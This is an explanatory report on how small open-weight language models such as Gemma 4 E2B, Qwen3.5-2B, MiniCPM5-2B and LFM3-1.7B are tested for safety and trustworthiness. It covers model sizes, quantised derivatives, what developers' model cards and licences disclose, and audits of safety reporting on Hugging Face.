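# Safety and trustworthiness evaluation of small open-weight language models

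## What counts as a small open-weight language model?

A small open-weight language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. It fits on a phone or laptop, and anyone can download and keep it. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi families all include such models. People run them directly for chat or coding help, and app makers build them into products, sometimes so that the app can work offline or private data can stay on the device.

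Most safety practice for language models developed around hosted services such as ChatGPT, where a company runs the model on its own servers and can log misuse, add filters and withdraw a version that behaves badly. Once someone downloads a model, its developer can do none of this, and the copy keeps working even if the developer later finds a problem. The remaining safeguards are the tests that developers run before release and the tests that outsiders run afterwards on the same files everyone else downloads. Any estimate of how much testing small models get depends partly on how one defines "small model" and "test".

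### Weights, training and altered copies

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They make up nearly all of what a user downloads, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. Open source is a stricter standard. The best-known definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also requires the training code and a detailed account of the training data. Hardly any well-known model meets it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition and finds none that includes the required information about data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish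 them. It finds that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Safety testers can run any experiment on an open-weight model, but they often cannot find out whether their test items were in its training data.

Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on requests and good responses turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions and usually declines some of them. Many developers publish both models, as Google DeepMind does with Gemma 4, its current family of open models.

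Small models often get some of their ability from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. After a model is released, other people can fine-tune or quantise it. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as medical notes or role-play dialogues. Quantisation stores each existing parameter with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the numbers less exact. Models changed in either way are called derivative models, as are merges of several models and other altered copies.

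### Why "small" has no fixed limit

Researchers define "small" to suit their study, and work on small models covers anything from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) sort the models into seven size classes. They put models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a separate class because so many popular models are that size.

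Even the parameter count of a single model can be ambiguous. The smallest Gemma 4 model is called E2B, where the "E" stands for "effective". Google DeepMind reports that it has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total. The rest are in large tables that hold a small set of numbers for every word-piece at every layer of the network. The model looks up entries in these tables without heavy calculation, so they add little to the running time, but they still take up space on the device.

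A larger model in the family, 26B A4B, also has two parameter counts, but for a different reason. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each word-piece. It runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but the device has to hold all 25.2 billion. Lambert and Brand classify such models by their total parameter count.

Memory is a better guide than either count, because it decides whether the model runs on a given device at all. The arithmetic is short:

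memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a billion parameters take up 2 GB. At 4 bits each, they take up 0.5 GB.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, effective parameters only | 2.3 billion | 4.6 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 E2B, all parameters | 5.1 billion | 10.2 GB | 2.6 GB |
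| Gemma 4 E4B, all parameters | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 50.4 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

Real files tend to be larger than the 4-bit column suggests, because quantisation programs usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision and store extra scaling factors. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a good 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6 27B takes 18 GB, which is about 5.3 bits per parameter.

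A phone also has much less memory available for a model than its specifications list. PrismML, a company that compresses models, says about 6 GB is usable on a 12 GB iPhone. The model has to share that with its working data, which grows with the length of the conversation. With all its parameters in memory, Gemma 4 E2B is far over the limit at 16 bits but fits easily at 4 bits. So the small models people run on phones are very often quantised.

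PrismML pushed the same method much further. Its Bonsai 27B is a copy of Qwen3.6 27B in which every weight is either +1 or −1 and each group of weights shares one 16-bit scaling factor. The company says the model uses 1.125 bits per weight. One bit stores the sign, and the extra eighth of a bit matches one scaling factor for every 128 weights. The formula then gives 3.8 GB, close to the 3.9 GB that PrismML reports. The model runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. A second version, meant for laptops, also allows zero and takes up 5.9 GB.

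Compression lowers PrismML's average score over fifteen benchmarks from 85.0 for the original model to 76.1 for the phone version. The mathematics score falls only slightly, from 95.3 to 91.7, but the score for operating software tools drops from 80.0 to 66.0. PrismML describes tool use as within a few points of the original, which fits the laptop version better, at 74.0. The fifteen benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, tool use, following instructions, knowledge and vision, but not safety.

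A small language model is best defined as one that runs on a phone or laptop. Parameter count is a less reliable criterion because compression can make a model with more parameters take up less space. Bonsai has five times as many parameters as Gemma 4 E2B, but its file is well under half the size of Gemma's 16-bit version. Most studies of small models have covered those with fewer than about 5 billion parameters. It is unclear whether their findings hold for a heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model such as Bonsai, which starts with more knowledge and skill than the models studied but also loses more precision through compression.

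### From the developer to the user

Bonsai also shows how several organisations can shape a model before it reaches a user. Alibaba trained Qwen3.6 27B and published the weights. PrismML compressed them and released the result on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it, including for profit. An app maker can download that copy, write the instructions the model receives before each conversation, decide whether to add a guard model (a separate classifier that screens for harmful content), and ship the result as a product. People who install the app may never learn that Alibaba or PrismML was involved.

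PrismML is unusual in being a company with a launch announcement. Volunteers and small groups do much of the work in the middle of this chain. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's own mid-year study, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format used by popular programs for running models at home. Qwen's developers published 54 of these, or about one in 530. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and copies ready for fine-tuning, is the platform's third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to a passage of the same study that Constellation Research quotes.

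Download records also support this. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models less than a year old in August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them locally. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had 9.6%, and Qwen's own account had 4.6%. Two of the ten most downloaded models in that group were 4-bit copies of very small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads on its platform rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

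The number of derivatives depends on the counting rule. The spring report counts more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. The mid-year study counts 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the start of December the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn study. That is about what the mid-year daily rate would produce. None of these figures separates derivatives of small models from those of large ones. On any of these counts, a developer could not realistically test every derivative of its model, and a published safety result for the original applies to a derivative only if the alteration left the relevant behaviour intact.

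### Which sizes people download

Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's report on the mid-year study. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the same figures but specifies that they cover only models of known size.

Most of those downloads are unrelated to chatbots. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), a community article that breaks down four fifths of the platform's downloads by type, attributes more than 45% of them to text encoders. These models turn text into labels or into lists of numbers for search engines, but do not write anything. Decoders, the type behind chat models, account for 9.5%. One encoder for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026.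 Because it cannot write answers, it should not be counted among the models that need testing for harmful ones.

Lambert and Brand's numbers are more useful here because they track only models that generate text, about 1,500 in total. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters account for 33.8% of downloads of these models, and all models under 10 billion account for about 75%. That leaves roughly 41% for the size classes up to 5 billion, the usual range of "small", which is a large share but only about half of the 83% figure.

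Downloads only roughly indicate use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including the many made by automated software. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, model and day. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, whose routine tests download a 125-million-parameter model. Such automated downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular. The large number of small models available also inflates these figures. When Hugging Face adjusted for that number using Lambert and Brand's data, the typical top-ten model of 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of models above 100 billion.

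Download counts can also understate use. As Lambert and Brand point out, an organisation that downloads a model once and serves it from its own systems counts only once. An app maker who puts a model in an app and distributes it to a million phones also counts once. Download counts show that small generative models are in wide circulation, but not how many people have one on their phone or which copy they have.

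### What an evaluation can cover

Evaluations of these models test either safety or trustworthiness, which many papers do not distinguish. A safety evaluation tests whether a model produces harmful output, has dangerous abilities or takes harmful actions. A trustworthiness evaluation tests truthfulness, calibration, fairness, privacy or robustness. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

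A model can do well on safety and badly on trustworthiness, or the reverse. Suppose a health app runs a model that refuses every request for help with poisoning someone but invents the maximum dose of a common painkiller. The model would pass a typical safety test and could still injure a user. The two categories overlap somewhat. A jailbreak, an input written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, tests robustness as well as safety, and leaking someone's private data is a harm as well as a failure of trustworthiness. But a single "safety score" averaged over both kinds of test hides which kind the model failed.

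Evaluation coverage can be pictured as a grid whose three dimensions are the risks, the versions of the model and the conditions of use. Suppose a tester of Gemma 4 E2B cares about six risks, such as instructions for violence, false medical claims or leaks of personal data, and four versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, a 4-bit copy and a fine-tuned copy. The model accepts text, images and audio, works in dozens of languages and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. Testing each of the three kinds of input in two languages, with the reasoning mode on and off, gives twelve conditions. The grid then has 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 cells, and it leaves out long conversations, access to tools and deliberate attacks.

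A typical published result, such as the rate at which the instruction-tuned model gives harmful answers to typed English requests with reasoning off, fills one cell. Researchers don't need to fill all 288 cells, because some combinations rarely occur in practice and a result in one cell is often decent evidence about its neighbours. They do have to test some of those neighbours to find out how good the evidence is, and the answer may well differ between, say, a change of language and a change of precision. The grid records only whether a result exists, so a filled cell may contain a careful measurement with human review, a percentage from an unreliable automatic judge, or a developer's assurance without a number.

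## What do developers publish about safety when they release one?

Developers usually publish a model card with a model's weights, describing the model's purpose, test results and limits. Some also publish a technical report, a longer paper on how they built and tested the model. For an app maker choosing a small model, these documents are often the only account of what the developer tested before release.

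Developers of small models publish plenty of figures on mathematics, coding and tool use, but very few on safety. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 did well in safety tests but gives no figures. The model cards for MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, two Chinese models of similar size, report no safety tests.

### What the documents contain

The table below compares five releases that can run on a phone. Two are the current Gemma 4 and its predecessor, Gemma 3n. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n* (2025) is the predecessor's own model card. *MiniCPM5-2B* is the model card for a 2.5-billion-parameter model from OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announces six models of about 2 billion parameters, including the text model LFM3-1.7B.

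The fifth, Qwen3.5-2B, came out in March 2026 but still appears to be Alibaba's newest model of its size. The later open models that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists up to August all have at least 27 billion parameters. On 4 December Alibaba released its first open Qwen4 model, which has 35 billion parameters. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (智东西, 2026) reports that it runs in 18 GB of memory, about what 35 billion parameters take up at 4 bits each. That is small enough for a laptop, and Alibaba has promised more small and medium sizes.

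| Release | Capability scores | Results on harmful output | Results for quantised files | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 15 per size in the card, more in the technical report | "Minimal policy violations", without filters; no figure | Memory sizes only | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 3n E2B and E4B | 29 per size | "Minimal policy violations", without filters; no figure | None; benchmarks run at 32 bits | Gemma Terms of Use, with a list of prohibited uses |
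| MiniCPM5-2B | 34 | None | None, though OpenBMB publishes several such files | Apache 2.0, plus a disclaimer in the card |
| Qwen3.5-2B | About 60 | None in the card | None in the card | Apache 2.0 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 29, three of them on knowledge and invented answers | None among the announcement's scores for this model | Memory size only | LFM Open License |

The comparison does not cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini or the small models from Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. Some of these releases may well include more safety figures than any in the table.

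OpenBMB is unusually open about how it trained MiniCPM5-2B, but not about safety. It publishes the model at four stages of training and much of the training data, and describes how it trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, writing and agent tasks before merging them into one. The model card does not mention training the model to refuse anything, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenBMB did so. A technical report might have included this information, but Alice39s told OpenBMB in *Tech report link incorrectly points to CPM-4* that the card's link leads to the report on an earlier generation. The card also cites that report, which dates from 2025 and cannot contain results for MiniCPM5-2B.

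The closest thing to a safety test in Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-2B is HallusionBench, which checks whether a model misreads images and so measures trustworthiness rather than safety. The model scores 58.0 with its reasoning mode on and 51.3 with it off. Frontier developers publish longer reports on a model's risks and safeguards, called system cards. Qwen's model card cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, but only for corrections to a tool-use benchmark.

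Qwen warns that, with reasoning on, Qwen3.5-2B is more likely than the larger models in its family to get stuck in a loop and never finish its answer. It advises developers to adjust the settings and watch the output as it arrives so they can stop a loop. The warning is useful because it specifies the model and the condition and gives developers something to do. None of the five releases includes a comparable warning about harmful output.

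All the safety results in the table are the developers' own. OpenBMB took some of its capability scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and marked them.

### What Google DeepMind reports about Gemma 4

Google DeepMind publishes one model card for all five sizes of Gemma 4, with separate capability scores for each. The scores vary widely by size. On Tau2, which tests whether a model can handle customer-service conversations using software tools, E2B scores 24.5% and the 31-billion-parameter model scores 76.9%. On a test of finding details in very long texts, they score 19.1% and 66.4%.

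The safety section covers all the sizes together. It lists five kinds of content that Google's policies are meant to prevent:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google DeepMind says it ran automated and human evaluations, and that "across all model sizes, the model produced minimal policy violations". It also reports major improvements over Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n in every category, while keeping unjustified refusals low.

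The card gives no figures for any of these statements. It does not name a test set, give the number of prompts or specify whether the reasoning mode was on. It also does not break the results down by model size, language or type of content. The statement about violations covers text and image inputs, but E2B and E4B also accept speech. The corresponding statement for Gemma 3n included speech.

Google DeepMind also doesn't specify whether the safety results are for the base or the instruction-tuned models, though it does specify that the capability scores are for the instruction-tuned ones. The card appears on the download page for the E2B base model, which had about 100,000 downloads in one month. If the safety results are also for the instruction-tuned models, someone who downloads the base model should not rely on them.

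The safety section of the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in July, mostly repeats the card and adds no figures, but it includes some new details about training. The team removed unsafe and toxic responses from its instruction-tuning data and included examples of hedging and refusing so that the model would invent fewer facts. The team writes that these examples improved the model's factuality scores, but it does not publish the scores.

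The report also refers to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for models that might have dangerous abilities, but contains no result from a dangerous-capability evaluation. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the team ran one on Gemma 4 or decided that models of this size did not need it. The team also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage" but does not explain how it would monitor copies on people's own devices.

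Even less safety evidence is available for the phone versions. Google DeepMind publishes its own quantised copies of Gemma 4, made by simulating low precision during training so that the model would adapt to it. Excluding its large lookup tables, E2B takes up 0.8 GB in the phone format, down from 4.6 GB. This is just under 3 bits per parameter, and the report describes the format as a mixture of 2-bit and 4-bit numbers. The team says quantisation has "minimal impact on quality", but the report gives only memory sizes for these files, with no safety results and no separate column in the main benchmark tables.

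### How much the missing numbers matter

Google DeepMind says it put Gemma 4 through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, its hosted frontier models, and did all the testing without safety filters. Leaving the filters off was the right choice because Gemma is released without them, so testing with filters would have made it look safer than it is. If the evaluations really were the same as Gemini's, E2B had far more testing than its model card lists.

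That would also mean Google DeepMind has results for each size and chose to leave them out. The Gemma 3n card says Google DeepMind keeps some test prompts from the development team, because a team that knows the prompts can tune the model to them. This may explain some of the secrecy. It is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but not to withhold the number of prompts or how often each model failed.

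A developer could fairly call a failure rate of either 0.1% or 3% "minimal." If an app receives 10,000 requests a month for content that Google's policies forbid, the model would produce 10 harmful answers at the first rate and 300 at the second. An app maker with an adult audience might accept 10 but not 300.

Even a perfect score would mean little without the number of prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer in a test, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) is roughly

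3 ÷ number of prompts

A model that shows no failures on 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure, and even then the limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 3n and significant improvements over earlier Gemma models. A fall in the violation rate from 10% to 5% would be a major improvement, but so would a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Without a figure for at least one generation, readers cannot use the comparison to work out how often any of these models violates policy.

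The older card is more informative in several ways. In it, Google DeepMind describes "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carried out to inform the decision to release the model. Notable results went to its internal Responsibility & Safety Council. The tests covered harmful content and bias, including stereotypes. Google DeepMind also admits that it used mainly English prompts, an important limitation for models trained on more than 140 languages.

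The Gemma 4 card omits all of this. Google DeepMind may well still run assurance evaluations and may have added prompts in other languages, but readers can't tell from the card. Someone building an app in Hindi could at least learn from the Gemma 3n card that they needed to do their own testing.

### Published figures that others can check

A named benchmark and a number allow other people to find mistakes. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Three developers have published a score for Gemma 4 E4B:

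| Who ran the test | Gemma 4 E4B on IFEval |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 96.7 |
| Liquid AI | 90.0 |
| OpenBMB | 44.4 |

OpenBMB's figure is less than half of Google DeepMind's. The two may have used different settings, or OpenBMB's software may have misread Gemma 4's output, which comes wrapped in special markers. OpenBMB's result is probably the faulty one, because Liquid AI's is much closer to Google DeepMind's. The benchmark seems stable enough, since OpenBMB and Liquid AI report similar scores for MiniCPM5-2B (86.7 and 87.8).

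Nobody could find a discrepancy like this in Gemma 4's safety results. If another laboratory found that E4B gave harmful answers to 5% of requests, Google DeepMind could reply that its own tests showed minimal violations, and both statements could be true.

Liquid AI publishes one figure that comes closer to what an app maker needs, though it measures trustworthiness and not safety. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and distinguishes between wrong answers and admissions of not knowing. One of its scores is a non-hallucination rate, and LFM3-1.7B gets 92.93. The other scores in Liquid AI's table fit this formula closely:

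non-hallucination rate = 100 × (1 − wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly)

The overall index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a reader can recover both.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | 7% | 86% | 92.9 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9% | 14% | 77% | 84.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% | 25% | 65% | 72.1 |
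| Qwen3.5-4B | 16% | 73% | 11% | 13.6 |

LFM3-1.7B scores high because it rarely gives an answer. It answers only one question in fourteen correctly, and almost half of the answers it does give are wrong. Qwen3.5-4B answers more than twice as many questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to nearly three quarters of all the questions. For an app that answers health questions offline, LFM3's behaviour is much safer, though a user might find it frustrating.

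Liquid AI ran these tests itself, and companies tend to publish benchmarks on which their models do well. But the scores are for the public part of the benchmark, so an app maker can run the same questions on a fine-tuned or quantised copy to see whether the rate has dropped.

### Licences and use policies

A developer that publishes no safety figures can still restrict how people use the model, usually through a use policy, which is a list of forbidden uses that the licence makes binding. For Gemma 3n, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* forbid every use listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy. People who distribute an altered copy may add their own terms if these don't conflict with Google's.

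Google dropped this arrangement for Gemma 4, which uses the Apache 2.0 license. That license has no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as a benefit to developers, who get well-understood terms for modifying and reusing the model.

A use policy still applies to people who run Gemma 4 on Google's servers. When Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum what the rules allowed (*GEMMA API. Important question*), someone apparently from Google replied that a prohibited use policy applied because Dawid_M was using the hosted service rather than downloaded weights. So Google forbids certain uses only where it can detect them. Dropping the restrictions for downloaded weights probably removes little protection, since a licence would not deter someone planning a crime. But the old terms gave Google legal grounds to act against a company that sold a harmful version of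 Gemma.

MiniCPM5-2B also has an Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenBMB adds a disclaimer to the model card, telling users to "configure their own safeguards" and prohibiting deliberate jailbreaking, injection attacks (hiding instructions in text that the model reads) and inducing harmful output. Taken literally, these demands conflict, because the only way to find out whether a safeguard works is to try to get harmful output past it. OpenBMB seems to expect such testing anyway, because it adds that users do it at their own risk. The prohibition probably doesn't bind anyone, since the licence contains no such restriction.

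Microsoft's card for *phi-4-mini-instruct*, a small model in its Phi family, avoids ambiguity about the licence terms by stating that nothing in the card restricts or modifies them. The Qwen3.5 models are available under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat, and the card for the 2B version adds no rules about use.

Liquid AI's own licence, the LFM Open License, covers LFM3-1.7B, according to TrustList's *LFM3-1.7B* (2026). Liquid AI based the licence on Apache 2.0 and added a limit on commercial use. Under this limit, described in Liquid AI's *LFM License*, a company with revenue above $10 million has to buy a commercial licence. People who fine-tune the model may keep the result private, so outside researchers may never get to test some of the versions in use.

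Liquid AI (2026) states in its documentation that its licence ends automatically if someone breaks the terms, and that person must then delete every copy. This is the closest any of these developers comes to being able to withdraw a model. But it depends on Liquid AI learning of the breach, and if Liquid AI discovers a fault in a model, users who have kept to the terms can keep using the faulty version.

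### What an app maker can do with them

All these developers leave much of the safety work to whoever builds the final product. Microsoft writes that it has not evaluated Phi-4-mini for every purpose, and that developers should evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness themselves, especially for high-risk uses. Google DeepMind encourages developers to add safeguards that suit their product and points them to a toolkit. This makes some sense, because Microsoft cannot know whether its model will be used in a children's game or a tool for lawyers, and an answer that is sensible in one may be harmful in the other.

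But an app maker needs a starting point. For example, a two-person company might want to build a homework helper for teenagers by fine-tuning a small model on school material, quantising it and shipping it inside an app.

If the company picks Gemma 4 E2B, it knows that Google DeepMind tested for sexual content and the promotion of suicide, two of the company's main worries, and found few problems. That is a reason to prefer Gemma to a model whose developer reports no testing. But the company can't compare Gemma's failure rate with any other model's. It also can't check whether its own changes made the model less safe, because it has neither the original score nor the test.

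A company that builds on MiniCPM5-2B or Qwen3.5-2B has to find or write a set of harmful requests, choose a way to judge the answers, and test the original model before it can start on its own version. Every other company that builds on the same model has to repeat this work, although OpenBMB or Alibaba could do it once and publish the results. The scores in the LFM3-1.7B announcement would save a company some of this work when testing for invented facts, but they don't cover harmful output.

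OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether a text breaks a given policy. OpenAI recommends against using them as chatbots, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives safety metrics for that use. OpenAI says that because the models are open, someone could use them as chatbots anyway, and it wanted to verify that they would still meet its safety standards. The report also includes a first evaluation of how the models perform in several languages.

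The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to smaller models. The lack of safety figures for Qwen3.5-2B matters even though Qwen intends the model for prototyping, fine-tuning and research, because it can already hold a conversation and people downloaded it about 227,000 times in one month. Its Hugging Face page lists 45 quantised copies.

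## How common is safety reporting across open-weight models?

Nearly every popular open-weight model comes with a model card, and most of the cards mention safety. Far fewer report a safety test in enough detail for an app maker to use the result. Several research teams have audited these documents, and their headline figures for safety reporting range from three quarters of models to one model family in 37, mostly because each team counted something different. None of these figures is for small models alone.

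### The 500 most-downloaded models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each model card for safety-related words and checked for a licence and a use policy.

| What the model has | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
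| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The share of models with a use policy depends on whether Qwen's policy is counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and counting their policy would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding it seems right, because someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face would never see it. Gemma models account for 17 of the 106 models with a use policy, and Google has since dropped its use policy for Gemma 4.

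Model cards used to be much rarer. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards in fewer than half of 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022, though the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section, and about nine in ten of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production use.

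Liang and colleagues looked for a particular section in the cards of all kinds of models, while Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related content in only the most popular models. The rise from 17.4% to 75.2% is therefore not evidence that safety reporting grew.

### What a keyword search counts

The 75.2% figure appears to come from the keyword search. Chae and colleagues took their keywords from twelve risk categories that NIST, the US standards agency, defined for generative AI. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256); and harmful bias (183).

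The finding that half of the most popular open models come with a discussion of weapons of mass destruction is probably inflated, because the CBRN list includes every word that begins with "capabilit", and almost all developers mention a model's capabilities when describing it. "Capabilities" is also on the information security list, which may be why those two categories ranked highest. The phrases below are invented, but the matches follow the published lists.

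| Phrase in a model card | Categories it counts towards |
|---|---|
| "strong coding capabilities" | CBRN; information security |
| "create a Python environment" | Environmental impacts |
| "trained on synthetic data" | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| "may give dangerous answers" | CBRN; dangerous, violent or hateful content |

The last phrase is at least about safety, but a developer can write it without testing anything. Chae and colleagues likewise criticise disclaimers in model cards, such as "may generate harmful content", because developers rarely say how they tested the model, how it failed or what kind of attack made it fail.

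The search can also miss real evidence. The lists omit "jailbreak", "refusal", "toxicity" and "safety", so a card with a careful table of refusal rates might match fewer keywords than one with a long installation guide. Overcounting is probably the bigger problem, because it comes from common words. The share of these 500 models with a published safety test is probably well below 75.2%.

A smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), classified information in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, only mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias and fairness, but often only superficially. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance scores. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes automatic counting difficult.

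### Grading the reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded developers' reports by hand. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research read what developers published at 186 model releases, both open and closed, and scored it on seven topics:

- 0: no evaluation reported
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem
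- 2: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

Google DeepMind's "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4 would probably get a 1 on this scale. The grading was fairly consistent. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and gave identical scores to 85.4% of them.

Four of the seven topics concern safety or trustworthiness, and the other three are environmental costs, financial costs and the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Developers reported nothing about sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, in 50% of releases. They reported nothing about unequal performance across groups in 65.1% of releases, about bias in 67.2% and about privacy in 82.8%. Companies scored an average of 0.97 on sensitive content, roughly the score for a vague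 mention.

Across all seven topics, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' average seems to include tests they published some time after release. When people choose a model, they have the release documents, and the quarterly scores for those alone average about 0.56.

The comparison with outside researchers is unfair to developers, however. Each release was scored on all seven topics and got a zero for every topic its developer ignored. An outside paper entered the dataset only if it evaluated something, so it could hardly score zero. The outside researchers' score of 2.64 is good evidence that they describe their tests well, but not that they test most models. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers concentrate on prominent American and Chinese models and give many others little scrutiny.

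Mamirov and colleagues also graded 50 models, using three language models as judges. Their program searched the web for documentation on each item of a weighted checklist, and the judges voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent. The evaluation cost less than $3. A few developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. The models lost the most points for documentation on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200 across all 50 models), invented facts (124 of 200) and child safety (116 of 200).

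xAI is near the top of this ranking, but it scored zero on every topic in Reuel and colleagues' audit. The timing may explain part of the difference, since Mamirov and colleagues included the documentation for Grok 4.1, which came out after the other team had finished collecting reports. That documentation concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, none of which is among Reuel and colleagues' seven topics. The automatic judges may also have been generous. Whatever the cause, a developer's rank in a transparency audit depends heavily on the checklist.

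A good rank also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because a developer can thoroughly document a high failure rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, recommends reporting disclosure and tested behaviour separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

### Popularity and the developer

Chae and colleagues found that more popular models were not better documented, even though more people depend on them. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained (R-squared below 0.01).

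That result covers only very popular models. Liang and colleagues did find a difference when they compared popular models with everything else on the platform. Of the top 100 model cards, 47% had an evaluation section, about three times the overall rate. Popularity may well distinguish maintained models from abandoned experiments without distinguishing the 20th most popular model from the 400th.

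The developer is a better guide to how much safety reporting a model card contains. In Chae and colleagues' sample, cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords and cards from Qwen contained few. The hand-graded scores follow the same pattern, so the difference is probably not just a result of longer cards. On sensitive content, Google averaged 2.0 and Meta 1.75, while Alibaba, which develops Qwen, averaged 0.4 over ten releases. Microsoft averaged 1.75, Mistral 0.45 and Hugging Face, which also makes its own models, 0.6.

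These averages can hide changes over time. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early models, including the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. In interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models, one company employee said evaluations are often run only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement.

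Whether a model is open or closed seems to matter less. Reuel and colleagues statistically analyzed developers' and outsiders' reports together and found no clear difference in reporting between open and closed models on sensitive content, bias, unequal performance or privacy.

### Tests suited to open weights

Even a developer that reports all its tests may have run tests better suited to a hosted service than to a downloadable model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and others, 2026) lists three reasons why open models need different treatment: people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

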